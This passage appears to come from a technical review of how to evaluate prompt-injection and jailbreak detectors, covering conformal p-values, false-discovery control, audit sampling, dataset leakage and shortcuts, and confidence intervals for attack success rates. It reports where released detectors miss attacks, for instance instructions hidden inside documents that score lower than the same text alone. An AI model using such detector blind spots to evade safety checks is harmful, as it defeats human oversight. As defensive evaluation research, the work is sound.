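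Exchangeability fails if the held-out prompts differ from the ordinary prompts that arrive later. Lee, Popov and Ren (2025), in *Full conformal novelty detection*, give the example of collecting harmless prompts from a selected group of people, whose prompts may look different from everyone else's. *WildChat* might have this problem as a reference for another service, because its users all agreed to be recorded. A weighted p-value corrects for the difference by giving more weight to the kinds of held-out prompts that are more common in the new traffic, but the researcher must know how much more common they are. Harmless prompts can also look like outliers when people start asking about different things, for example because of a new product or an exam season.

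The 1% guarantee is an average over many possible held-out sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the actual FPR varies from one set to another. With 999 held-out prompts and a cut-off of 0.01, the FPR follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990, so it would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of sets. That range corresponds to roughly 5,000 to 17,000 false flags per million prompts. The paper also provides adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%. The adjustment lowers power because it makes p-values larger. With 1,000 held-out prompts, for example, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038.

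### Controlling the share of false flags

A researcher who tests a million prompts at a cut-off of 0.01 should expect about 10,000 false flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flags that are false. For *m* prompts and a target rate α, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *k*α/*m*.
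3. Flag the *k* prompts with the smallest p-values.

Here is the procedure for ten invented p-values with a target of 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit (rank × 0.10/10) | Within limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.061 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.140 | 0.06 | no | no |
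| 7 | 0.290 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.470 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.680 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.10 | no | no |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the procedure flags four prompts, including the third, even though it exceeds its own limit. A plain cut-off of 0.10 would flag five. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false flag, would use a cut-off of 0.10/10 = 0.01 and flag only one.

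The 10% limit applies to the average over many batches, so more than 10% of these four flags could be false. A flag counts as false only if the prompt is an ordinary one from the reference population, so a strange but harmless prompt of a kind missing from the reference counts as a correct discovery, even though a security team would call it a false alarm.

Conformal p-values computed from the same held-out set are not independent, because if that set's scores are unusually low, every new prompt looks more extreme. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps the average share of flags that are false below the target. Other procedures are less robust, such as Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. When there are three new prompts for every held-out one and both sets are large, its false alarm rate is about 20%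 instead of 5%.

Rare attacks remain a problem. Suppose the service with a million prompts has 999 held-out prompts and a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and the procedure flags prompts with that value only if there are at least 10,000 of them. About 1,000 ordinary prompts and at most 1,000 attacks will have it, so the procedure will almost always flag nothing. More held-out prompts would allow smaller p-values, but the detector would also have to be much better. To catch 900 attacks with only 100 false flags, it would need an FPR of 0.01%.

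Lee and colleagues tested a related method on malicious prompts. They drew 2,000 harmless prompts as a reference, then batches of 80 harmless and 20 malicious prompts, and repeated this 1,000 times. Their method uses all the reference prompts both to train the score and to calibrate it, and it generally found more of the malicious prompts than methods that split the reference in two. But two conditions made the test easier and are unlikely to hold in a real log. A fifth of each batch was malicious, and the harmless prompts came from the same pool as the reference, which guaranteed exchangeability.

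For each prompt in a stream of attacks, Qian and colleagues calculate a separate conformal p-value for each known attack method. Their detector averages the evidence against each method over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-fitting method looks implausible three times in a row. It detected 46% of unseen attack methods, compared with 65% for an alternative that used the whole history of the stream. However, old prompts can keep affecting the alternative's decisions after an attacker changes method.

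### Auditing the flags

The calculations so far assume known error rates. To estimate them for a live service, a researcher has to label random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged prompts. If group *h* contains N_h prompts and she finds a_h attacks among the n_h that she labels, then

estimated number of attacks = Σ N_h × a_h / n_h

Each labelled prompt therefore stands for N_h/n_h prompts in the log.

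Suppose she audits the service's 10,890 flagged and 989,110 unflagged prompts. She labels 400 flagged prompts and finds 33 attacks, so the estimated precision is 8.25% (95% Wilson interval 5.9% to 11.4%), or about 898 attacks among all the flagged prompts. This part of the audit takes little labeling and is fairly accurate.

Finding the missed attacks is much harder. She labels 2,000 unflagged prompts and finds no attacks. The estimated TPR is then 100%, but the upper 95% limit on the share of attacks among unflagged prompts is 0.15%, or about 1,480 missed attacks. Even if the 898 were exact, the TPR could be as low as 38%. If she had found one attack, it would have represented 495 others, and the estimated TPR would have dropped to 64%. To lower the upper limit to 200 missed attacks, she would have to label nearly 15,000 unflagged prompts without finding an attack.

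She can make better use of her labels by sampling more heavily where she expects missed attacks. The detector's own score may be a poor guide, since Biswas found that missed attacks scored close to zero. A different kind of detector or user reports may be more useful. If a second detector picks out 5,000 of the unflagged prompts, and she finds eight attacks in a random sample of 500 of them, she can estimate that the group contains 80 missed attacks. She still needs a random sample of the remaining 984,110 unflagged prompts, because both detectors may miss the same attacks.

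Base rates also affect the labelling. If she mistakes one ordinary prompt in 1,000 for an attack, she should expect two such errors among 2,000 unflagged prompts, and weighting would falsely add 989 to the estimated number of missed attacks. A second person should therefore check every apparent attack in the unflagged sample without knowing the first label.

### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when people check the items that a test marked positive more often than the rest. In an invented log of 10,000 prompts, 1,000 are attacks. The detector flags 600 of the attacks and 450 ordinary prompts. Analysts label all 1,050 flagged prompts and a random tenth of the 8,950 unflagged ones. That sample contains 40 missed attacks and 855 ordinary prompts.

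| | All prompts labelled | Partly labelled, no weights | Partly labelled, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 600/1,000 = 60% | 600/640 = 94% | 600/(600 + 40 × 10) = 60% |
| FPR | 450/9,000 = 5% | 450/1,305 = 34% | 450/(450 + 855 × 10) = 5% |
| Precision | 600/1,050 = 57% | 57% | 57% |

Without weights, the estimates greatly overstate both the share of attacks the detector catches (TPR) and the share of harmless prompts it flags (FPR). Precision is unaffected because it depends only on the flagged prompts. If the analysts had labelled only flagged prompts, both the TPR and the FPR would have been 100%, regardless of the detector's quality.

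The weights are correct only if the analysts choose the unflagged prompts at random. Suppose they pick 895 that look suspicious and find 200 attacks. Multiplying by ten would give 2,000 missed attacks, five times the true number, and a TPR of 23%.

The bias can also carry over into the next detector. The company might treat its 8,950 unflagged prompts as harmless and use them as the held-out set for conformal p-values, even though 400 of them (4.5%) are attacks. Even if a new detector scores every attack above every ordinary prompt, a new attack of the kind the old detector missed could score below some or all of these hidden attacks, so its p-value could be anywhere up to about 0.045. At a cut-off of 0.01, the new detector would miss about 78% of such attacks.

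## Do detectors keep their accuracy on prompts from new sources?

Researchers usually train a detector on most of their labelled prompts, chosen at random, and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the prompts at random into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four. Both methods measure how well the detector handles more prompts like those already in the collection. A company that installs the detector may receive prompts from sources outside the collection, and detectors often do much worse on those.

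### Copies on both sides of a random split

Data leakage means information about the test prompts reaches the detector during training. Near-duplicates are a simple cause. Suppose a dataset contains five versions of a template, and each version independently has a 20% chance of landing in the test set. If one version lands there, the probability that at least one of the other four is in the training data is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%.

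Near-copies of training data in the test set can greatly inflate a detector's measured true positive rate (TPR). If 400 of 1,000 test attacks have a near-copy in the training data, and the detector catches all of those but only half of the other 600, its measured TPR is 70%, compared with 50% on the attacks without a near-copy.

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) evaluate a commercial detector and describe a way to estimate how much near-duplicate prompts inflate its score. They put all near-duplicates of a prompt in the same fold, repeat the cross-validation, and compare the result with that of the random split. They acknowledge that their matching method misses paraphrases and translations, which can still leak between folds.

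Regrouping cannot remove leakage from pretraining. Goehausen and Sousa consider it almost certain that well-known prompt-injection datasets are in the pretraining data of the language models on which developers build detectors. Newly written prompts avoid this problem but can differ from public ones in difficulty. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that every detector tested was less accurate on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones. The new prompts hid their requests in professional contexts, while the public ones were openly harmful, so accuracy may have dropped because the new prompts were harder as well as unfamiliar.

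### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

A detector can also benefit from a random split when there are no duplicate prompts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Six datasets contained only attacks and five contained only ordinary prompts. (Fomin merged two password-extraction datasets for most of the analysis, leaving six with both classes.) Any feature that identifies a single-class dataset also predicts the label of every prompt in it.

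One of the attack-only datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to extract a password from an assistant. In this benchmark, every Mosscap prompt follows the same system message, which contains the password and forbids the assistant to reveal it. A detector could recognise that message, classify every prompt after it as an attack, and get a perfect score on Mosscap in a random split. But it would also flag a harmless question to the same assistant. A feature like this, which predicts the label only because of how researchers assembled the data, is called a dataset shortcut.

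Biswas had a similar problem with a detector trained on standalone prompts. The detector flagged nearly every document from outside its training data, including the harmless ones, so it was detecting unfamiliar text. Biswas discarded it and tested released detectors instead.

### Leaving one dataset out

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, researchers train the detector on every dataset but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. Fomin did this with simple classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Here are the AUCs for classifiers built on four models:

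| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four detectors score almost the same in cross-validation, but their scores differ by up to nine points on unfamiliar datasets. An official test set can also be misleading if it comes from the same source as the training data. With Llama, such a test set gave an AUC of 0.997.

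The drop in accuracy varies widely between datasets. On Jayavibhav, a public collection of attacks and ordinary prompts, the Llama classifier was 94.5% accurate when its training data included the dataset and 69.1% accurate when it did not. On SafeGuard, another mixed collection, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The results can also depend on the model. With Llama, the classifier caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, but with the smaller Qwen model it caught none.

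Part of the drop in AUC may come from pooling scores across classifiers. Fomin calculated each AUC from the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. Suppose one classifier gives ordinary prompts 0.3 and attacks 0.6, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.9. Each separates its own dataset perfectly, but the first classifier's attacks score below the second's ordinary prompts, so with equal numbers of each the pooled AUC is 0.75. Such differences would cause errors in a service that uses one threshold, but they don't mean the classifiers are unable to recognise attacks.

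Single-class datasets do not explain the whole drop. When Fomin restricted the analysis to five mixed datasets, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation. The five exclude BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, because 95% of its prompts are attacks.

### When the held-out dataset has only one class

Accuracy equals TPR on a held-out dataset that contains only attacks, and one minus the FPR on one that contains only ordinary prompts. Neither figure is very informative alone, because a detector that flags everything scores 100% on the first dataset and 0% on the second. AUC is undefined for either dataset because there are no pairs of attacks and ordinary prompts to compare.

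Accuracy is misleading when all or nearly all of a dataset belongs to one class. The Llama classifier's 98.9% on InjecAgent doesn't show how often it would flag harmless tool outputs, because the dataset has none. Its 82.6% on the Enron emails means that it flagged 17.4% of ordinary business mail. Flagging everything in BIPIA, which is nearly single-class, would give an accuracy of 95%, well above the classifier's 63.1%.

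Pairing attacks with ordinary prompts lets a test measure both missed attacks and false alarms. One of the test sets in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) combines injections from one dataset with prompts from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. But the two classes come from different sources, so differences in style could help a detector separate them. A stronger test would use ordinary prompts in the same format as the attacks, such as the same emails with and without a hidden instruction.

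### How Fomin looked for shortcuts

To identify shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a program that converts activations into a larger set of features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A classifier gives each feature *j* a weight *w*ⱼ. The retention of a feature is the smallest fraction of that weight that remains when any one dataset *i* is left out of training:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

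A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is left out has a retention of 3%. Fomin classed features with a retention of 50% or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 30% and 56% with a cut-off of 70%.

Some shortcuts are hard to recognise without this test. Six of the 14 Llama features were much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, as a real sign of an attack would be. But one of them had a retention of 3% when Fomin left out Jayavibhav.

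Low retention doesn't prove that a feature caused the drop in accuracy. When several features carry similar information, retraining a classifier can shift weight from one to another and leave its predictions nearly the same. Deleting all 14 shortcuts changed the average AUC on held-out mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, so Fomin does not claim that they explain the drop.

There is better evidence that information about datasets is hard to separate from information about attacks. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for the baseline. Fomin then removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions barely changed it. None of the seven remedies in the paper raised accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

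### Released detectors and hidden instructions

Fomin also tested four detectors that other developers had released. This table compares their detection rates with those of the Llama classifier, which never trained on the dataset under test:

| Detector | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Instructions hidden in documents | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 0.4% |
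| Llama Guard | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's classifier | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 6.8% |

Deepset flagged most ordinary prompts as well as attacks, so its high detection rates are of little use. The other three missed most hidden instructions. Fomin's classifier caught more of them but had a higher FPR, so a fair comparison needs equal FPRs. At an FPR of 3.0%, it caught 60.4% of hidden instructions, against 27.4% for Llama Guard. At 0.4%, it caught 20.5%, against 37.3% for Prompt Guard 2. This last result contradicts the paper's summary, which says that the classifier also beats Prompt Guard 2 on these attacks at equal FPR.

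These results don't isolate the effect of a new source. The developers may have trained their detectors on some of the same datasets, and the detectors have different purposes. Meta designed Llama Guard to recognise harmful content, but a hidden instruction to forward an email may not contain any. ProtectAI v2 detects injections, so a plain harmful request is outside its task.

That mismatch also affects a result in *GuardNet* (2026), which reports that ProtectAI v2 had a perfect F1 score on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and an F1 of 0 on JBB-Behaviors. The paper attributes the difference to memorisation. But the harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests, and ProtectAI v2 caught none of those in Fomin's test either. Memorisation may have contributed to the perfect score, but the detector probably scored 0 on JBB-Behaviors because it wasn't designed to catch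 such requests.

Biswas separates two kinds of hidden instruction. "Harmful" ones insert scams or misinformation, while "hijacks" only change how the model answers, for example by making it translate its reply. The study covers ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Each detector kept the threshold that gave it a 1% FPR on a dataset of direct injections:

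| Test data | ProtectAI: missed / false flags | Prompt Guard 86M: missed / false flags | Prompt Guard 22M: missed / false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 55% / 1.0% | 53% / 1.0% | 84% / 1.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 14% / 1.3% | 1% / 16.6% | 8% / 19.6% |
| Hidden, harmful | 65% / 39.7% | 22% / 14.5% | 90% / 2.7% |
| Hidden, hijack | 69% / 39.7% | 69% / 14.5% | 97% / 2.7% |
| Harmless with trigger words | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

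The detectors missed more than half of the direct injections, so they performed poorly even on the source used to set their thresholds. Misses did not always increase on a new source, and all three detectors caught most jailbreaks. On NotInject (last row), ProtectAI flagged nearly half of the harmless prompts. All the hidden instructions come from a single dataset, BIPIA, so the results may not hold for other documents.

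A further experiment suggests why hidden hijacks are hard to detect. ProtectAI gave the same harmless-sounding instructions an average attack probability of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Length does not explain the drop, because an instruction scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary text and 0.60 with the same amount of meaningless padding.

### Does the detector's confidence match its accuracy?

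If a detector is well calibrated, 80% of the prompts it scores at 0.8 are attacks. To measure the calibration error, researchers usually sort the scores into bins and calculate

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

where *n_b* is the number of prompts in bin *b*, *N* is the total, *c_b* is the average predicted probability in the bin and *a_b* is its share of attacks.

On attacks alone, *a_b* is always 1, so the error is the average of one minus the score. The 0.91 that Biswas reports for Prompt Guard 86M on harmful hidden instructions therefore shows that most attacks got low scores, but not that the detector is miscalibrated. Attacks make up 7% of that test set, so a detector that gave every prompt a score of 0.07 would be almost perfectly calibrated overall, yet its error on attacks alone would be 0.93.

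The study's main measure, severity, is the same average over the missed attacks only. These attacks scored so close to zero that severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test set with enough misses to calculate it. But a missed attack by definition scores below the detector's threshold, and the thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so severity could not have been lower than 0.972 for any detector and had to exceed 0.996 for Prompt Guard 86M. Biswas acknowledges this limit and reports that missed attacks scored well below the thresholds on average. Even so, severity was stable across test sets largely because of how it is defined.

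### Why the false positive rate moves

A threshold tuned for a 1% FPR is the score that 1% of ordinary prompts from one source exceed. At another source, the FPR is the share of that source's ordinary prompts that exceed the same score. Suppose the scores of ordinary prompts at the first source are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the threshold is 2.33. If the mean at the second source is 1 and the distribution is otherwise the same, about 9% of its ordinary prompts will score above the threshold.

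In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how detectors that use the internal signals of four language models from 2023 and 2024 perform on prompts from a new source. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate (FPR) on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' prompts from *ToxicChat*, one detector, MTK, had an FPR between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Because the threshold was set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could plausibly have raised the FPR to about 9%.

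Resetting the thresholds using *ToxicChat* prompts brought MTK's FPR back to 3.2–5.4%, but MTK then missed more attacks. On Llama 2, its average detection rate across 12 attack families fell from 97% to 57%. For one family, it caught 11% of attacks at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because the attacks' scores were concentrated just below the threshold. A reader who saw only that family's AUC, which was 0.94, would miss this problem.

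Whether a new threshold helps depends on why the detector failed. At its original threshold, Prompt Guard 86M missed 22% of harmful hidden instructions and flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. When Biswas reset the threshold to give a 1% FPR on BIPIA's harmless documents, the detector missed 68% of the harmful instructions. ProtectAI missed 99% of hijacks after the same adjustment because its scores did not separate them from harmless documents. A general-purpose model that Biswas used as a detector missed 81% of hijacks at its original threshold, but its AUC was 0.91 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so a lower threshold should catch more.

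An average FPR can hide this variation between sources. Goehausen and Sousa chose one threshold that gave an FPR of 1.0% across 16 datasets. The same threshold gave 2.7% on NotInject, even though most of NotInject was in the training data each time. In Fomin's study, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on which dataset was held out.

### Which split answers which question?

| Split | What the detector has not seen | Question about deployment |
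|---|---|---|
| Random | the individual test prompts | How well does it handle more prompts from the same mix? |
| By template family | every version of a test template | Can it recognise new templates from familiar sources? |
| By dataset | every prompt from one source | How well will it work for a new service that has no labelled data of its own? |
| By date | everything after a certain day | How well will it work next month at the same service? |

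These splits can be combined. A split by date may put the same template in both the training and test data, which is realistic if attackers reuse templates but is a weak test of accuracy on new ones. Grouping prompts by template as well would test this harder case.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits its data by date, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, and this rose to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining it weekly on its own predictions, without new human labels, kept the overall miss rate at about 0.3% with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

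### Is leaving out a whole dataset too harsh?

The results of Piet and colleagues support the objection that leave-one-dataset-out tests can underestimate a detector's accuracy in deployment. A company can label some of its own traffic, and many attackers copy known jailbreaks, so a deployed detector rarely faces a completely unfamiliar source. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only training examples of a format. Datasets also define attacks differently, so some apparent errors may be disagreements about labels. Fomin accepts that the tests can underestimate accuracy when the datasets do not resemble real traffic.

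However, the split by date was probably too easy. Piet and colleagues made about 3,000 of their jailbreaks by inserting different harmful requests into only 76 texts, chosen largely by popularity. Nearly all the jailbreaks came from sites where people share them, while the ordinary prompts came from *WildChat*, so the detector could have learned to tell the sources apart. Piet and colleagues also included only reusable jailbreaks written by people, and they expect retraining on the detector's own predictions to fail if a completely new technique appears.

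Leaving out one dataset can also be too lenient a test, because similar datasets remain in the training data. Fomin's classifier caught 71% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when they were left out one at a time, but only 45% when both were left out together. Duplicates across datasets can also leak into the test. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, which may have made the false positive rate look better than it was.

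The objection is therefore strongest for a service that keeps labelling its own traffic and mostly receives recycled attacks. Training on that service's older traffic and testing on its newer traffic would better predict its future miss rate. For a company that buys a detector and uses it without local data, testing on a dataset left out of training is much closer to the real situation. The false alarms that Tehabsim and colleagues measured show that ordinary users' prompts alone can make a source unfamiliar to a detector, even if the attacks are old.

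Local data can fix a specific weakness in a detector, but sometimes reduces its detection of other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's reference examples with attacks from a family that it had almost entirely missed on Llama 3. MTK's detection rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average for the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of the target family and cut the average for the others from 47% to 10%.

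## How uncertain is a measured attack success rate?

The attack success rate (ASR) varies from one sample of prompts to the next, even if every sample comes from the right population. How much it varies depends on the number of prompts, how closely they resemble one another, and how many responses the model gives to each.

### One response per prompt

Suppose a researcher draws *n* base prompts independently from a population and collects one response to each. If *p* is the success rate in that population, the number of successes *k* follows a binomial distribution. The estimate *k*/*n* has a standard error, the typical size of its sampling error, of

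standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The estimated success rate is 50%, with a standard error of 4.1 percentage points and a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Two attacks with measured rates of 45% and 55% on benchmarks of this size could easily be equally effective.

There are several ways to calculate such an interval. The textbook method, the normal interval, takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, using *k*/*n* in place of the unknown *p*. Wilson's method instead keeps every value of *p* for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that value of *p*. If *p̂* is the observed rate and *z* is 1.96, the limits are

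( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Beyer and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates a confidence interval from exact binomial probabilities. When *k* attacks succeed, the interval's lower limit is the success rate at which *k* or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

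| Successes | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |
| 2 of 100 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |

The three methods agree closely at 50%, but near zero the normal interval includes impossible negative rates or shrinks to a single point. It shrinks because the method calculates the standard error from the observed rate, and both are zero when no prompt succeeds. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 100 prompts has a 13% chance of containing no successes, and the normal interval then excludes the true rate. Across repeated samples, it would contain the true rate only about 87% of the time.

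In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true rate. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval in large samples. They drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated datasets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every dataset size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

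Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, later ran a broader set of simulations for samples under 100 and also recommends Wilson's method for a single rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal interval, but his argument assumes many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that interval for benchmarks with thousands of questions. Wilson's method is just as easy to run and works for both small and large samples, so there is little reason to use anything else for a simple success rate.

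### What zero successes can show

If an attack fails on all of *n* independent prompts, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is the value of *p* at which that outcome would have a probability of 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 100 prompts with no successes, the upper limit is 2.95%. An attack with a true rate of 3% could plausibly fail 100 times in a row, yet it would succeed about 300 times on a service where people try it 10,000 times. The limits in the table are higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on each side, instead of 5% on one side.

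Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same calculation to work out how large a test must be. Ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 prompts with no successful attacks, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000, far more than most public benchmarks contain.

Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two specific rates. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under the other. For 520 prompts without a success, the size of AdvBench, it is

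- (0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰ = 0.07 for a rate of 1% against 0.5%
- (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77 for a rate of 0.1% against 0.05%

Finding no successes among the 520 makes a 1% rate about 14 times less plausible relative to 0.5%, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.05%. A single success would prove that a weakness exists, but it could also be evidence that the weakness is rare. It would favour 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about seven, because a 1% rate should have produced about five successes.

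These numbers assume independent prompts, so with AdvBench's many near-duplicates, 520 failures probably rule out less than the formula suggests.

### More prompts or more responses?

A researcher can average out the randomness in a model's responses by collecting several for each prompt, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from sampling the prompts.

Let θ be the probability that a response to a particular prompt counts as a success. It varies between prompts, and its average over the population is the one-shot ASR. Suppose the researcher collects *K* responses to each of *n* prompts and averages all the results. For a given prompt, the average of *K* responses has a variance of θ(1 − θ)/K, because each response is a separate draw. The prompts themselves add the variance of θ. Together these give the formula that Miller derives:

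variance of the estimate = ( Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)] / K ) / n

Here E[ ] means the average over prompts. Increasing *n* shrinks both terms, but increasing *K* shrinks only the second, so the variance can never fall below Var(θ)/n, however many responses the researcher collects for each prompt.

In Miller's example, θ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(θ) is 1/12 and the average of θ(1 − θ) is 1/6. The standard errors are then:

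| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 4 | 400 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.5 points |

Four hundred prompts with one response each give a more precise estimate than 100 prompts with unlimited responses. A researcher who collected four responses to each of 100 prompts and treated them as 400 independent trials would report a standard error of 2.5 percentage points instead of the correct 3.5.

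The benefit of repetition depends on how much the prompts differ. If an attack always works on half the prompts and never on the others, extra responses add nothing. If it works on every prompt 50% of the time, 100 prompts with four responses each are as good as 400 prompts. (Counting a prompt as a success when any of its responses succeeds gives ASR@N, which is a different quantity.)

The floor on the variance disappears if the researcher only wants to know the success rate on these particular prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats the benchmark as a fixed set and models only the uncertainty within each prompt, so enough responses can make its intervals as narrow as desired. This suits a company that tests each version of its model on the same list of forbidden requests, but the intervals would be much too narrow for a claim about requests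 not on the list.

Researchers can remove the randomness by having the model always choose its most likely next word, a setting called greedy decoding. Beyer and colleagues report that most research on attacks does this, although deployed chatbots usually sample their words. Miller advises against it because it can change the success rate itself. Suppose every prompt in a test succeeds on 20% of sampled responses, but greedy decoding always leads to a refusal. The measured ASR would be 0% on every run, so repeating the test would not reveal the 20% rate.

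### Prompts that share a template

The clustered standard error allows for the tendency of prompts from one template to succeed or fail together. If *s* is a prompt's result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and *s̄* is the average over all *n* prompts, Miller gives the formula

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all pairs of different prompts *i* and *j* from the same template, counting each pair in both orders. A pair adds to the sum when both results are above average or both are below it. If results within a template are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out, and the clustered standard error is close to the ordinary one. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

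To plan a study before any results exist, researchers can use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar results are within a template. It is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference and 1 if prompts from one template always give the same result.

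Suppose a dataset has 500 prompts, ten from each of 50 templates, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 prompts carry as much information as 500/5.5, or about 91, independent prompts. With a measured ASR of 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points, whereas the ordinary formula gives about 4. Writing more variants of the same templates would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 50/0.5 = 100 independent prompts.

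The result depends heavily on ρ, which researchers have to estimate from data. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it for a benchmark of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants. For a small mathematics model, ρ was about 0.74. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and measured how much the score varied:

| 100 problems drawn from | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals containing the true score |
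|---|---|---|
| 100 templates | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 templates | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 templates | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 templates | 9.2 points | 51% |

Attack templates may have a different ρ. Qiu also averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the random variation between responses and so makes ρ higher than it would be for single responses. But the table shows how badly an ordinary interval can fail when a dataset has few templates.

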